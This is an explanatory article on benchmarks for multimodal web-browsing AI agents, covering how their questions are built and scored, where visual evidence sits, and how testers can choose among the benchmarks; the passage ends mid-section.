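# Benchmarks for web search that requires images: how they are built, run and read

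## What multimodal browsing benchmarks measure

A multimodal browsing benchmark is a set of questions for testing whether an AI system can find facts on the open web when some of the information is in pictures. The system under test is a browsing agent, a language model that answers a question by calling search and page-reading tools over many steps. It is also multimodal, meaning that it takes images, and sometimes video, as input along with text. A judge, usually a second language model, compares each final answer with a reference answer, and the tester reports accuracy, the share of questions whose answer the judge marks correct.

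Researchers have published at least nine such benchmarks since 2024. Three are named after BrowseComp, a text-only test, and most of the others use it as their point of comparison.

### BrowseComp

Jason Wei and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI released BrowseComp in April 2025. It has 1,266 questions with short answers. *VisSearch-Bench* (Wu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) describes BrowseComp's targets as facts that are hard to find but easy to verify. An invented example is "Which brass band won a regional contest in the year its rehearsal hall burned down, and later hired a former Olympic rower as its conductor?" Each clue fits many bands, and probably no page mentions all three, so a searcher has to try one candidate after another. But checking a proposed name takes only a few minutes, and the judge only has to decide whether two names match.

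*MMSearch-Plus* (Tao, Teng and colleagues, 2025) reported scores below 2% for the leading multimodal models of the time, even with browsing tools. Systems built for long searches scored far higher on BrowseComp. Wizwand's *Web Browsing and Navigation on BrowseComp*, a compilation of published results, lists OpenAI's Deep Research at 51.5% and its ChatGPT agent at 68.9% in a comparison from November 2025. The general-purpose models o3 and GPT-5 scored 49.7% and 54.9% in the same comparison.

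In 2026 the best systems reached about nine questions in ten. The figures below come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement, from Steel.dev, a vendor that keeps a running list of reported scores, and from R&D World (2026), which took its numbers from the developer Anthropic's own documentation. (A token is a word or a piece of one, the unit in which developers count what a model reads and writes.)

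| System | Reported | Set-up | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | several agents | 93.3% | R&D World |
| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | July 2026 | four agents in parallel | 92.2% | Steel.dev |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | one agent | 91.5% | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | history compressed after 300,000 tokens | 91.2% | Steel.dev |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | one agent, up to 10 million tokens | 90.8% | Steel.dev |
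| Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | one agent | 88.0% | R&D World |

These are developers' own figures, and OpenAI gives each model's best result at any effort setting. In at least one outside check, OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models, ran the test in August 2026 and got 89.0% for Claude Opus 5, with a 95% range of 86.2% to 91.3%. Anthropic's 90.8% falls inside that range.

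The order at the top of the table doesn't mean much. If one treats the 1,266 questions as a random sample, a score near 90% has an uncertainty of about 1.6 points either way, which is more than the gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. The set-up matters more. Every score depends partly on the harness, the software around the model, which includes its tools, step limits, prompts and handling of tool results. For the same open model, Qwen3.5, Steel.dev records 69.0% when the harness condenses old search history and 78.6% when it discards that history.

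A high score also doesn't show that the agent found its answers by searching. In a study covered by The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know*, researchers from the Harbin Institute of Technology and the Chinese company Xiaohongshu tested eleven models without any tools. MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of BrowseComp correctly from what it had retained in training. The researchers then removed from the search index every document that supported an answer, and gave the models back their search tool. M2.5's score dropped to 8.0%, and Kimi K2.6's dropped from 25.5% without tools to 2.3%.

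The Decoder takes this as a sign that agents mostly use the web to confirm answers they already have. The first result supports that reading. The second fits it less well, because an agent that merely confirmed its own guesses, whatever the search returned, would have kept most of its 44.5%. M2.5 evidently changes its answers in response to what it finds or fails to find. Together, the two results show that a correct answer is weak evidence of how the agent reached it. This is equally true when the missing fact is in a photograph.

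### What a text test leaves out

Take the brass band one step further. "In the photograph of the winners on the town historical society's website, which instrument is the woman nearest the banner holding?" Suppose the caption gives the year, the contest and everyone's name from left to right, and doesn't mention instruments. The answer is still short and still easy to check: a flugelhorn, say. But an agent that reads only text can do all of the difficult searching, identify the band, open the right page, and then have nothing to answer with except a guess. (It wouldn't be a hopeless guess. A brass band has more cornets than anything else, so a careful question writer would avoid asking about a cornet player.)

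The instrument in the photograph is visual evidence, which means information needed for the answer that is in an image, chart or video frame and not in the surrounding text. Its absence from the text matters because if a newspaper report of the contest names the flugelhorn soloist, the agent can answer without looking at the photograph. This is a shortcut, a way to reach the right answer without the visual evidence the question was meant to require.

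Attaching a picture to a question does little to prevent shortcuts. Tao and colleagues argue that in MMSearch, an early benchmark with image questions, a good image search engine often returns pages whose text already contains the answer, so a language model without vision can compete. They also found it odd that the image benchmarks of the time were much easier than BrowseComp, since real-life visual searches often need more reasoning than text searches.

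### The agent loop and the five usual tools

A browsing agent works in a loop. The model reasons about what is still missing, calls a tool, reads the result, and starts again with that result added to its history. Wu and colleagues write the history after *t* steps as

*h*ₜ = (*q*, *I*₀, (*a*₁, *o*₁), …, (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ))

Here *q* is the question and *I*₀ is the set of images that come with it, which may be empty. Each *a* is an action, such as a search query, and each *o* is the observation the tool returned, as text or an image. The model chooses its next action, *a*ₜ₊₁, based on *h*ₜ, and eventually stops searching and answers.

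The model can use only the history and what it retained from training. A photograph that no tool returns therefore can't affect the answer, even if it is on a page the agent has opened.

*VisBrowse-Bench* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) gives its agents five tools, a set typical enough to treat as standard. In the brass band example, an agent would probably start with text search. It sends a query ("brass band contest winners hall fire") and gets back a ranked list of page titles, short extracts and web addresses. Suppose one extract, from a local newspaper, names a likely band.

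To read a page, the agent supplies its web address and a note of what to look for. Zhang and colleagues have a second language model read the page and return a short written conclusion. Tao and colleagues use Google's Gemini model to summarize each page in two parts, one for content that may help with the question and one for anything that links the page's pictures to the question's own image. These summaries are useful because a long search produces a great deal of text and a model can take in only so much at once. But when the agent opens the historical society's page, it may receive only two sentences about the contest and the year, and not the photograph.

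Image search is one way around this. It also takes a query in words, but it returns a list of images, each with a title and the address of the page it appears on. A search for the band's name and the year of the contest might bring up the group portrait directly.

In a reverse image search, the query is an image, and the tool returns similar images and the pages they appear on. People mostly use it to identify something they have only a picture of. Our agent already has the band's name, but it could use the tool to look for a sharper copy of a poor scan, or for a second page that gives the picture's date.

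Cropping means cutting out part of an image to enlarge it or search with it. In a wide portrait of thirty musicians, the woman by the banner takes up so little of the frame that a flugelhorn and a cornet would look much the same in her hands. Cropping makes the instrument larger. A crop can also work better as a search query. The full portrait will tend to match other rows of people in uniform, while a crop of the banner's emblem is more likely to find other images of that emblem.

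Harnesses differ in how much they help the agent choose which part of an image to examine. Zhang and colleagues give the agent a tool for cropping images as it searches. Tao and colleagues instead overlay each question image with numbered boxes that people have checked beforehand, and the agent picks a box to enlarge or to search with. Because someone has already decided which parts of the picture are worth a closer look, the agent gets a good deal of help that it would not have with the historical society's photograph.

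### Where the visual evidence can sit

An agent can encounter visual evidence in the question, in search results, or on a page or in a video it reaches later. Where the evidence appears greatly affects what a benchmark tests.

Most multimodal benchmarks put at least some of it in the question. Of the 204 tasks that Wu and colleagues wrote, 187 start with one or more images. The simplest case is a photograph of a building and a question about its architect. One reverse image search turns the photograph into a name, and everything after that is text search. Zhang and colleagues make this their main complaint about earlier benchmarks: once the first image has yielded a name or a caption, the rest of the task is ordinary text browsing. (They were introducing a rival benchmark, so some severity is to be expected, but Wu and colleagues say much the same about some existing tasks.)

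Some questions can require an agent to combine several clues from an image. Tao and colleagues chose pictures with several small clues, such as tiny lettering, variations in a uniform, or a broadcaster's on-screen graphics, and asked about things outside the frame. An agent might have to work out which of many nearly identical matches a frame comes from before it can say who scored next. No single clue identifies the match, and searching with the whole image may well return the wrong one.

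An image search returns several candidates, some near-duplicates and some irrelevant, and the agent has to look at them to tell which is which. Suppose the brass band won the contest two years running and wore the same uniforms both times. The photographs' titles may not help, and the banner might be the only difference between them. Wu and colleagues include a category of tasks for such look-alikes, in which the agent compares local shapes, textures or markings in the question's image with those in the images it retrieves, and checks the result against written records. An agent that takes the first plausible result can fail these tasks even if it makes no reading mistakes.

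Visual evidence that turns up later in the search, like the historical society's photograph, is the hardest to plan for because nothing in the question shows the agent what the picture looks like. Wu and colleagues give a longer example, in which an agent must find every work in a catalogue that meets some visual condition. It must first establish the full list of entries, then inspect an image of each, and then combine the results, and one missed entry can spoil the answer. Zhang and colleagues built their questions so that each needs at least three steps from one fact to the next and at least two pieces of visual evidence. They had two experts confirm for every question that the visual information was indispensable.

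Multimodal browsing benchmarks can also include video, but none of the five tools plays it. Zhang and colleagues object that in two earlier benchmarks, MM-BrowseComp and MMSearch-Plus, the core evidence is often in videos or special files that an agent's tools cannot access. In those cases, the tester cannot tell from a wrong answer whether the model could have understood the evidence, because the harness had no way to reach it.

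Testers need to find out whether an agent uses visual evidence when it is available, and how much accuracy the agent loses without it. To answer the first question, they check the record of the agent's actions and observations to see whether it retrieved the decisive image and whether the answer depended on that image. To answer the second, they run the same agent on the same questions with and without access to images during the search. The accuracy lost is the multimodal gap. Both runs include any images that come with the question, so the gap mostly reflects what the agent finds while searching.

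When Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro image tools in addition to text search and page reading, its accuracy on their 169 questions rose from 38.5% to 40.2%, a difference of three questions. The images may have been less necessary than the experts thought, with the model finding shortcuts. Or they may have been necessary, and the model used them poorly despite having every tool it needed. Both explanations are compatible with the two accuracy figures.

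## Choosing a benchmark by what its images are for

Gemini 3 Pro's gain of three questions from image tools depends on the benchmark as well as the model. If a question needs only the image it starts with, and the model recognizes what that image shows, the agent can answer it just as well without image tools. So it helps to know what a benchmark's images are for before choosing it.

A high score means different things depending on what a benchmark's images are for. An image can replace a name in the question. It can contain small details that the agent has to read before it can search. Or the agent may have to find the image on the web and perhaps compare it with others.

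### Images that stand in for a name

*MMSearch* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of someone who inherits his grandfather's medals and doesn't know their names to explain why a search engine should accept pictures. The engine could identify each medal by matching a photograph of it to an illustrated table on the web, after which the rest of the task is ordinary reading.

MMSearch has 300 questions, 171 with an image and 129 without. The news questions are about events from May to August 2024, which models of the time couldn't have seen in training. The knowledge questions are about rare facts that then-leading models, such as GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had failed to provide.

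Jiang and colleagues split a search into three steps instead of letting the model browse freely. They test each step separately, then run all three in sequence as a fourth task. In the requery task, the model rewrites the user's question as a query for a text search engine. If the question has an image, the harness first runs a reverse image search and shows the model a screenshot of the results. The score measures how closely the model's wording matches an annotator's query.

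In the rerank task, the model picks the most useful web page from a fixed list that gives each page's title, a short extract and a screenshot of the top of the page. It earns 1 point for a page that the annotators thought likely to contain the answer, half a point for a doubtful page and nothing for an irrelevant one. In the summarization task, the model extracts the answer from the contents of one suitable page. The end-to-end task combines the three steps, so the model works from its own query and its own choice of page.

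Summarization and end-to-end answers get an F1 score, which measures the overlap between the words of the answer and those of the reference. If the reference is "flugelhorn", the answer "silver flugelhorn" scores two-thirds, because it includes the whole reference but half of its own words are surplus. The overall score is then

overall = 0.75 × end-to-end + 0.10 × rerank + 0.10 × summarization + 0.05 × requery

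A model that scores 40 end to end, 80 on rerank, 60 on summarization and 50 on requery would get an overall MMSearch score of 46.5. Wu and colleagues use only the end-to-end score when they run agents on MMSearch, so they would report 40 for this hypothetical model. Two correct MMSearch scores for the same model can therefore differ by several points.

A high score shows that a model can turn a question and a picture into one good query, choose a page and find the answer on it. It doesn't show much about long searches, because the pipeline allows only one text search and one page, or whether the model knows when to search with an image, because the harness does this automatically. The News questions are also dated, because the training data of a model trained in the past year probably covers the summer of 2024. Jiang and colleagues promised to update these questions when newer models' training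 data covered them, so a tester should check the date of the copy in use.

*WebWatcher* (Geng, Xia and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about an agent of that name, but it also introduces BrowseComp-VL, a benchmark of 399 questions that require a much longer text search. The language model GPT-4o first wrote each question as text, then replaced the name of one person, place or thing with a picture and a phrase such as "this entity".

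The 199 questions at level 1 need several steps but refer to everything else by name. The 200 at level 2 replace names, dates and quantities with vaguer descriptions. An invented level 1 example pairs a photograph of a lighthouse with the question "Which museum in Bergen holds the original lens of this lighthouse?" At level 2, the question might become "This structure lost a component in the first half of the last century. Which institution in a nearby port later acquired it?" The second version is harder only because of its wording, since the photograph is used to identify the lighthouse in both.

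An agent with good reverse image search and poor vision could do well on BrowseComp-VL. A high score mostly shows persistence at text search, plus enough vision (or a good enough tool) to identify the starting point.

### Details that the agent has to read

A reverse image search helps less when the picture is one frame of a long broadcast. Tao and colleagues built the 311 questions of MMSearch-Plus from frames of online videos and screenshots of figures and tables in research papers. They looked for pictures that a direct Google image search wouldn't identify.

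Some of their questions about things outside the frame are about space, such as who a person is when he is off screen or has his back to the camera. Others are about time, such as what happens in the next episode.

Tao and colleagues label 94 of the questions easy and 217 difficult. A question is easy if either of two models from 2025, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered it without search or with image search alone. By definition, those two models score zero on the difficult questions under the same conditions. For a model from 2026, the "difficult" label means only that these earlier models failed the question under those conditions.

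VDR-Bench, which Zeng and colleagues released in February 2026, has a similar purpose and many more questions. Rival papers agree on its main points. Hou, Gu and colleagues (2026) report in *InterLV-Search* that it has 2,000 questions and was built semi-automatically. Wu and colleagues explain that its questions require searches with regions of an image, so that an agent can't match the whole image and read the answer off the result. They list no partial credit. Zhang and colleagues mention several rounds of cropping.

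A high score on MMSearch-Plus or VDR-Bench would show that an agent can pick out the informative part of a picture and search with it, a visual skill that MMSearch hardly tests. But a question may require this skill only once. Zhang and colleagues gave these two benchmarks as their examples when they complained that multimodal tasks turn into text browsing after the first image.

### Images that the agent has to find or compare

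MM-BrowseComp, from August 2025, was an early attempt to make agents find visual evidence during the search. Wu and colleagues, who tested agents on it, describe 224 expert-written questions in 22 subtasks and report that 57% of the questions include an image. The other 96 or so contain only text, so the agent has to find any image they depend on in web pages or search results.

The benchmark has a stricter metric than most, called strict accuracy, which counts an answer only if the agent also supplied the required supporting evidence. It also reports ordinary accuracy and a checklist score for the steps the agent completed. A high strict accuracy score would be fairly good evidence that an agent had taken the intended route, but a low one is harder to interpret, given Zhang and colleagues' objection that some of the evidence is in videos and special files.

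The 300 questions in *BrowseComp-V3* (2026) are designed to avoid this problem, because the question writers had to use evidence that public search tools can reach. The questions have three levels, based on how much visual information the agent has to combine. At level 1 (89 questions), the agent connects one region of an image with text. In the brass band portrait, this might mean reading the banner and finding the band it belongs to. Level 2 (140 questions) requires combining several regions, such as the emblem on the banner, the uniforms and the town hall in the background. Level 3 (71 questions) requires combining several images, perhaps this portrait and one from the following year, to establish which player had left.

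The benchmark labels difficulty separately from these levels, on a scale from easy to expert, and a higher level doesn't mean a harder question. It also reports a process score, the average share of a question's required intermediate findings that the agent got right. Of the five models with process scores for each level, four scored higher at level 3 than at level 2.

VisBrowse-Bench is smaller, with 169 questions. Its published statistics also list 177 unique questions, which can't be right, so users should count the questions in the file. The experts who wrote it started from a person or thing, found an event connected with it, found a picture connected with the event, and moved on to someone or something new in the picture, then repeated the process. A high score should mean that an agent can look for a picture it hasn't seen and get information from it that no caption contains.

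Hou and colleagues think the pictures in BrowseComp-V3 and VisBrowse-Bench mostly come at the end of the search, when the agent finds one, reads off a color or a count, and answers. They wanted pictures that determine what the agent searches for next.

One example starts with an unnamed city (Hangzhou) whose best-known view combines a lake, pavilions, pleasure boats and modern towers. The agent has to find another provincial capital in the same country (Wuhan), whose best-known view centers on a many-tiered traditional building above greenery and water. It then uses text to get to Wuhan's twin town Galați, a river port in Romania, and to Galați's other twin, Mumbai. Finally, it has to find the picture of Mumbai and give the color of a large dome on the left (red).

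InterLV-Search has 2,061 questions in three levels. The 975 questions at level 1 describe something in words, and the agent has to find a picture of it and read one detail from the picture. The 225 at level 2, including the Mumbai question, need at least two rounds of visual search. Both levels use a fixed pool of 14,943 entries with pictures from Wikimedia, so an agent searches the same material every time. Level 3 has 861 questions on the open web. In 340 of them, the agent has to investigate several candidates, compare them and continue from the one it selects.

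The Mumbai question may not need its pictures. A model could use what it learned in training to name Hangzhou and Wuhan from the descriptions, and it could also give the color if the domed building is the Taj Mahal Palace hotel, as it probably is. Many answers in the first two levels are colors, counts or materials, which are also easy to guess. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 41.3% at level 1 without tools and 46.1% with them. A high score at level 1 shows visual search only to the extent that it exceeds the same model's score without tools.

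VisSearch-Bench has the widest range of visual work. Wu and colleagues sorted its 204 tasks into five families:

- Set-wise visual search (68 tasks) requires the agent to cover every member of a set. One task shows twelve museum objects and asks which of four photographic set-ups each should have. This depends on whether the object is flat and whether its longest side reaches 150 cm, so the agent has to identify all twelve and look up their measurements.
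- In sequential visual search (34 tasks), each finding leads to the next. A photograph of a building leads to a wing of Somerset House in London, then to its architect, then to the shared workshop inside it, and finally to the street entrance that has no steps.
- Hybrid wide–deep search (34 tasks) joins a chain of steps to a set. Part of a film poster leads to *Toy Story 3*, then to Woody's former rival Buzz Lightyear, then to the actor who voices him, and then to the other main films with that actor. The agent compares the posters of all these films to find those with an amusement park in the background.
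- Competitive visual disambiguation (34 tasks) is about look-alikes. One photograph shows a laboratory device with a silver frame and perforated plates. An agent first took it for a holder for sample plates, but it is a cutter for testing grains of barley.
- In visual-structure-guided search (34 tasks), the layout of an image sets the order of the search. One image is a map of shuttle buses in Yosemite National Park. The agent follows the purple dashed arrows, looks up the facilities at each stop, and halts at the first stop with at least seven.

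VisSearch-Bench gives credit for accuracy only when an answer is completely right. An agent that gets eleven of the twelve museum objects right earns none, although it earns some process score. High accuracy would therefore show careful bookkeeping as well as good vision. The amount of bookkeeping varies a lot between task families. Wu and colleagues' own solutions average 24 steps on the set-wise tasks and only 4 on the look-alikes, so a poor result on sets may just mean that the agent lost track, while a poor result on look-alikes probably reflects trouble with the images.

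Some tasks need images much less than others. In a successful Somerset House run that Wu and colleagues print, GPT-5.5 used one reverse image search and then worked from text. They criticize earlier benchmarks for this pattern. The average over all 204 tasks hides such differences, so the scores for each task family are more informative, but they are rough because one answer in a family of 34 tasks changes the score by almost three points.

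### The benchmarks side by side

The entries for MM-BrowseComp and VDR-Bench in this table come from the rival papers mentioned above.

| Benchmark | Date | Questions | Place of the visual evidence | Who wrote the questions | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMSearch | September 2024 | 300 | image in 171 questions; page screenshots | annotators | weighted score over four tasks |
| BrowseComp-VL | August 2025 | 399 | question image | GPT-4o | accuracy |
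| MM-BrowseComp | August 2025 | 224 | image in 57% of questions; web pages; image results | experts | accuracy, strict accuracy, checklist score |
| MMSearch-Plus | August 2025 | 311 | small details of question images | annotators | accuracy |
| VDR-Bench | February 2026 | 2,000 | regions of question images | models and people | final answer only |
| BrowseComp-V3 | February 2026 | 300 | question images; images found during the search | postgraduate researchers | accuracy, process score |
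| VisBrowse-Bench | March 2026 | 169 | question images; images found during the search | domain experts | accuracy |
| InterLV-Search | May 2026 | 2,061 | images found during the search | Gemini 3.1 Pro; GPT-5.4 with human reviewers for level 3 | accuracy |
| VisSearch-Bench | 2026 | 204 | image in 187 questions; images found during the search | annotators | accuracy, process score |

Most of the papers from 2026 have a comparison table with benchmarks as rows and desirable features as columns. In the tables for BrowseComp-V3, VisBrowse-Bench, InterLV-Search and VisSearch-Bench, only the authors' own benchmark has a tick in every column. This needn't be dishonest, since authors choose the columns and naturally pick the features they took care to include. But it makes the tables poor guides to which benchmark is best.

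The tables aren't fully reliable on matters of fact either. MM-BrowseComp has a cross for "fine-grained progress metrics" in the *BrowseComp-V3* table but a tick for "partial credit" in Wu and colleagues'. Wu and colleagues describe the checklist score that earned the tick, so they are probably right, unless the *BrowseComp-V3* table uses a much narrower definition. Similarly, MMSearch-Plus has a tick for reasoning over several images in the *BrowseComp-V3* table but a cross in Zhang and colleagues'.

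Hou and colleagues inspected the questions of earlier benchmarks by hand and marked a benchmark as not requiring an ability only if at least 90% of its questions didn't need it. They marked VisBrowse-Bench as not requiring two or more visual retrievals, even though its writers required two pieces of visual evidence per question. Both claims can be true if the picture that comes with the question counts as one of the two pieces. The agent would then usually have to find only one more, which would limit how much accuracy it could lose without image tools. A tester can check this by reading twenty or thirty questions and noting which images the agent would have to find for itself.

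### Which benchmark to use

MMSearch is still useful for checking the parts of a search product separately. Its rerank and summarization tasks use stored pages, so they are easy to repeat, and a lower score on one of them shows which part got worse. BrowseComp-VL suits a product whose users photograph something and then ask a hard question about it. Neither would reveal much about how an agent uses pictures it finds partway through a search.

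A developer who has just added a cropping tool needs a benchmark in which cropping matters, either MMSearch-Plus or VDR-Bench. VDR-Bench has the advantage of size, with 2,000 questions to MMSearch-Plus's 311. If an agent gets about 40% of questions right, and the questions are like a random sample, its score is uncertain by about 2 points either way on VDR-Bench and by more than 5 on MMSearch-Plus. A new tool might well change the score by less than 5 points.

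The first two levels of InterLV-Search are the best choice for comparing versions of an agent months apart, because their pool of images stays the same while the web changes. The tester should also run each version without tools, to account for correct guesses.

BrowseComp-V3 is the best choice for comparing agents with people. Participants with PhD-level expertise, an ordinary browser and up to 30 minutes per question got 68% right. On MMSearch-Plus, human testers got 22.8% with at most 20 minutes. The best models of 2025 had already passed that score, so beating people on MMSearch-Plus is less impressive than it sounds.

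VisSearch-Bench is probably the best benchmark for measuring how much an agent relies on images it finds while searching. Its tasks involve many kinds of visual work, and Wu and colleagues have published results for three models with and without access to retrieved images, so new results can be compared with theirs. VisBrowse-Bench is a reasonable second test because Zhang and colleagues made a similar comparison on it with more models. MM-BrowseComp's strict accuracy can serve as a further measure, provided that the harness can open the videos and files the questions depend on.

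## Writing questions whose answers depend on images

What a writer starts with largely determines how much the question depends on its images. Some writers added an image to a finished text question. Others started with an image, or planned the whole search and then decided which steps should require one. Adding an image to a text question takes by far the least work, but it produces the questions that depend least on their images.

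### Converting text questions automatically

Geng and colleagues built BrowseComp-VL by converting text questions. For a level 2 question, they start from a Wikipedia page, whose title becomes the root of a tree. They follow *k* links from that page, then *k* links from each page they reach, down to a depth of *d*. The number of pages in the tree is

(*k*ᵈ⁺¹ − 1) / (*k* − 1)

With *k* = 3 and *d* = 3, the tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 pages, each about one person, place or thing. A program then randomly picks a smaller connected group of pages, whose links form a path from the root to a target. The tree has 27 routes from the root to its outermost pages, so one starting page can yield many questions.

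In an invented example, the path runs from Tarnholm Lighthouse to its designer, then to an engineering society he founded, then to the society's first president. GPT-4o first writes a plain question: "Who was the first president of the Coastal Engineers' Society, which the designer of Tarnholm Lighthouse founded in 1889?" It then makes the details vaguer: "Who first led the professional body that the designer of Tarnholm Lighthouse set up late in the nineteenth century?" For Level 1 questions, GPT-4o skips this second step.

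Geng and colleagues next drop any target that a photograph can't show well, such as a date. For each remaining target, they fetch two images from the web, and GPT-4o replaces the target's name with a phrase like "the object in the image". It also writes a short query about the images, which here might be "Which lighthouse is this?" Each image makes a separate item, so one text question can become two picture questions with the same answer.

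The selector then removes an item if the rewritten question is unchanged or still contains the name. Geng and colleagues write that they look for the name in the original question, but they presumably mean the rewritten one, since the original always contains it. Next, GPT-4o rates how well each image fits the question and answer, which should remove a photograph of a ferry called *Tarnholm*.

In the other filter, called the examiner, GPT-4o has to answer the short query from the images and their captions. If it can't name the lighthouse, the filter discards the item. The captions keep a good photograph from failing just because GPT-4o doesn't recognize the tower. But they also let a bad photograph pass, since GPT-4o can get the name from the caption even if the tower is only a speck on the horizon.

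Neither filter takes the picture away to see whether the question still works. And because of the way the question was built, the agent can hardly need the picture for more than one step. The text question is a chain of look-ups:

answer = president(society(designer(Tarnholm Lighthouse)))

Conversion changes only the innermost term:

answer = president(society(designer(identify(photograph))))

GPT-4o wrote the other look-ups from the text of web pages, and they still rely on text. Once a reverse image search returns the lighthouse's name, the agent has only the original text question left to answer. Replacing a second name with a photograph wouldn't help much, because the agent would then identify two things at the start instead of one.

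Geng and colleagues' own agent behaves in a way that fits this account. On BrowseComp-VL, 62% of its tool calls were text searches, whereas on three other image benchmarks, including MMSearch, image searches made up at least about a third of its calls. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Geng and colleagues instruct the agent, in the tool's description, to use image search only once, and a single call is a smaller share of a long search than of a short one. Still, the instruction suggests that they expected one look-up of the picture to be enough.

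### Starting from a picture

MMSearch-Plus uses a method that Tao and colleagues call spatial-temporal extrapolation. An annotator starts with a picture of an event and asks about something that the picture doesn't show but the event determines.

Annotators pick frames and figures from videos and research papers collected on a set list of subjects. A suitable picture is unclear or cluttered, shows something unfamiliar, and can't be identified with a direct image search. The annotator masks faces and license plates, then writes the question. In one published question, the picture is a scene from a video game and the answer is the name of the previous level, "Exercise Hall". Finally, the annotators change or drop questions that leading models can answer without searching.

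Another question from Tao and colleagues, "What was the singer's performance time?", comes with a photograph of a 2025 concert. They describe the kinds of clue the agent should use and roughly how it gets from those clues to the festival's schedule. The details that follow are invented to show how such a search might reach an answer.

In the photograph, a screen behind the stage shows half a line of lyrics. The agent searches for the words and finds the song and its singer, who played eleven festivals that summer. It then crops the large inflatable heron next to the stage, searches with the crop, and finds the heron in pictures from a festival that took place in both Leeds and Rotterdam, which leaves two concerts. A brewery's sign at the edge of the photograph appears only in the Rotterdam pictures. The Rotterdam schedule lists the singer from 21:40 to 22:35, and a second copy of the schedule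 gives the same times, so this is the answer.

The agent uses the concert photograph three times, and each clue rules out concerts that the other clues don't. The agent gets only a name from the lighthouse photograph.

The wording of MMSearch-Plus questions also contains few clues, and the questions average only 12.5 words. The 311 tasks have 279 distinct wordings but 306 distinct answers, so the same wording often has a different answer when the picture changes. BrowseComp-VL instead has two pictures for one question and one answer.

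But once the agent has identified the event, it can still do the rest of the search by reading text. Tao and colleagues print a run for a question about which other games the publisher of a pictured video game released in 2024. The agent enlarges a character in the picture and searches with the crop. The first page it finds doesn't help, but the title and thumbnail of the search result point to the game, *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, and the next result confirms it. The agent can then look up the publisher and its other releases in text, so the question has the same structure as the lighthouse question, except that the picture is harder to identify.

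Lettering is a particularly weak clue. Tao and colleagues inspected ten runs per model on pictures that contained logos, signs or other writing. In eight of o3's runs and seven of Gemini 2.5 Pro's, the model read the words and used only text search from then on. Reading small or blurred words takes vision, but the agent has to do it only once. Clues without words, like the heron, are better for questions meant to make agents search with parts of a picture.

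### Planning the search path first

More than 20 researchers, including master's and doctoral students, built *BrowseComp-V3* (2026) in five stages:

1. Experts decide on the mix of subjects, levels and path lengths. They write model questions, complete with images, intermediate findings and answers, and instructions for the annotators.
2. Annotators explore the web in fields they know, using the five usual tools. They record the whole search, divide it into intermediate findings, and note which ability each piece of evidence requires.
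3. Verifiers repeat the recorded search and check its logic, evidence and answer. They send faulty questions back for revision. The team then has leading models attempt the rest and drops the easy ones.
4. The team converts the records into a common format that both people and programs can read.
5. Experts check the finished questions for safety, privacy and factual errors.

Annotators in the second stage have the same kinds of tools as the agents being tested, so they can't build a question on evidence those tools can't reach. The team also prefers facts that don't change over time and short, objective answers.

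In the third stage, a verifier who repeats a recorded search learns that it works, but not whether a shorter search could reach the answer without the images.

Wu and colleagues built VisSearch-Bench in a different order. Their annotators first chose a public source with a definite list of members, a reliable image for each, and facts that can be checked independently. They fixed the source before writing the question so that the reference answer wouldn't depend on what a model happens to find. Next, they arranged the material as an evidence graph, a network that links each object to its images and to the facts about it. The annotator then picked a route through the graph that fit one of the benchmark's five task families and wrote a question that hid the intermediate points. Each question comes with a full solution and links to its sources, and human reviewers inspected every question.

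One task asks the agent to decide which of 30 measured drawings of Old Main, a building in West Virginia, show a complete exterior elevation (a flat view of one outside face of the building). The drawings come from the Library of Congress, whose catalog gives them generic titles that don't distinguish elevations from floor plans, so the agent can't sort them by title. Because the collection has exactly 30 drawings, "all the elevations" has a definite answer.

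Wu and colleagues' harness makes this task very difficult, though. It allows at most 20 images per task, so an agent that had to look at each of the 30 drawings separately would reach the limit before it finished. In a failed run they print, the page reader also returned the image files as raw data that the agent couldn't view. The agent classified 2 drawings and reported that it couldn't verify the others. A person with an ordinary browser would probably find the task tedious but manageable. The second stage of BrowseComp-V3 would have exposed the image-file problem, because the annotator would have run into it too.

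Another task requires the agent to return to the same image repeatedly. The image has a column for each of several people, and each column gives the number of a file in an online archive of film assets. The agent looks up file 5231, finds out who uploaded it, reads the next number from that person's column, and continues this way through six files. GPT-5.5 matched the first number with another file's details, so it read the next number from the wrong column. The route it reported ended at the right file but left out two of the six files and included three that don't belong.

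The agent needs both the image and the archive to follow this route, but a typed copy of the columns would apparently work just as well as the image. This is hard to reconcile with Wu and colleagues' principle that captions, or text read off an image, must not be able to replace the critical visual evidence. A writer who counts how often an agent has to consult an image can therefore overestimate how much vision the question requires.

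### Cost and scale

By a rough count, the blurred lighthouse question takes seven calls to GPT-4o: three to write and blur the text, one to convert it, two to judge the images, and one for the examiner. It needs no human review unless it goes into the test set, which experts check by hand. Geng and colleagues used this pipeline to produce 180,000 text questions for training and kept 100,000 picture questions. Each text question can yield up to two picture questions, so between 28% and 56% of the text questions led to at least one that was kept.

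The other three benchmarks have 815 questions in total. The solutions to Wu and colleagues' 204 tasks total 3,593 steps, with a mean of 17.6 per task and a maximum of 61. If an annotator needed five minutes to work out and record each step (a guess), the solutions alone would have taken about 300 hours, before any review.

| Benchmark | Starting point | Who checks the questions | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
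| BrowseComp-VL | linked web pages | GPT-4o; experts for the test set | the picture only replaces a name |
| MMSearch-Plus | video frame or figure from a paper | annotators, with the help of models | the search often turns to text once the agent knows the event |
| BrowseComp-V3 | exploratory web search | verifiers, models and experts | repeating a path doesn't reveal other paths |
| VisSearch-Bench | fixed public collection | human reviewers, with the help of programs | a task can exceed the limits of the harness |

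Another drawback of automatic conversion is that GPT-4o both writes and judges the questions, so it may well miss its own mistakes. Some bad items may do little harm in a training set of 100,000, but they matter more in a test of a few hundred questions. For a test that size, planning the path first is probably worth the labor, at least if the tester wants to know how agents use images they find during the search.

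### Rewriting the lighthouse question

Automatic conversion turns the lighthouse question into "Who first led the professional body that the designer of the object in the image set up late in the nineteenth century?" To make a later step depend on an image, the writer can keep the first two steps (identifying the lighthouse and finding its designer) and replace the others.

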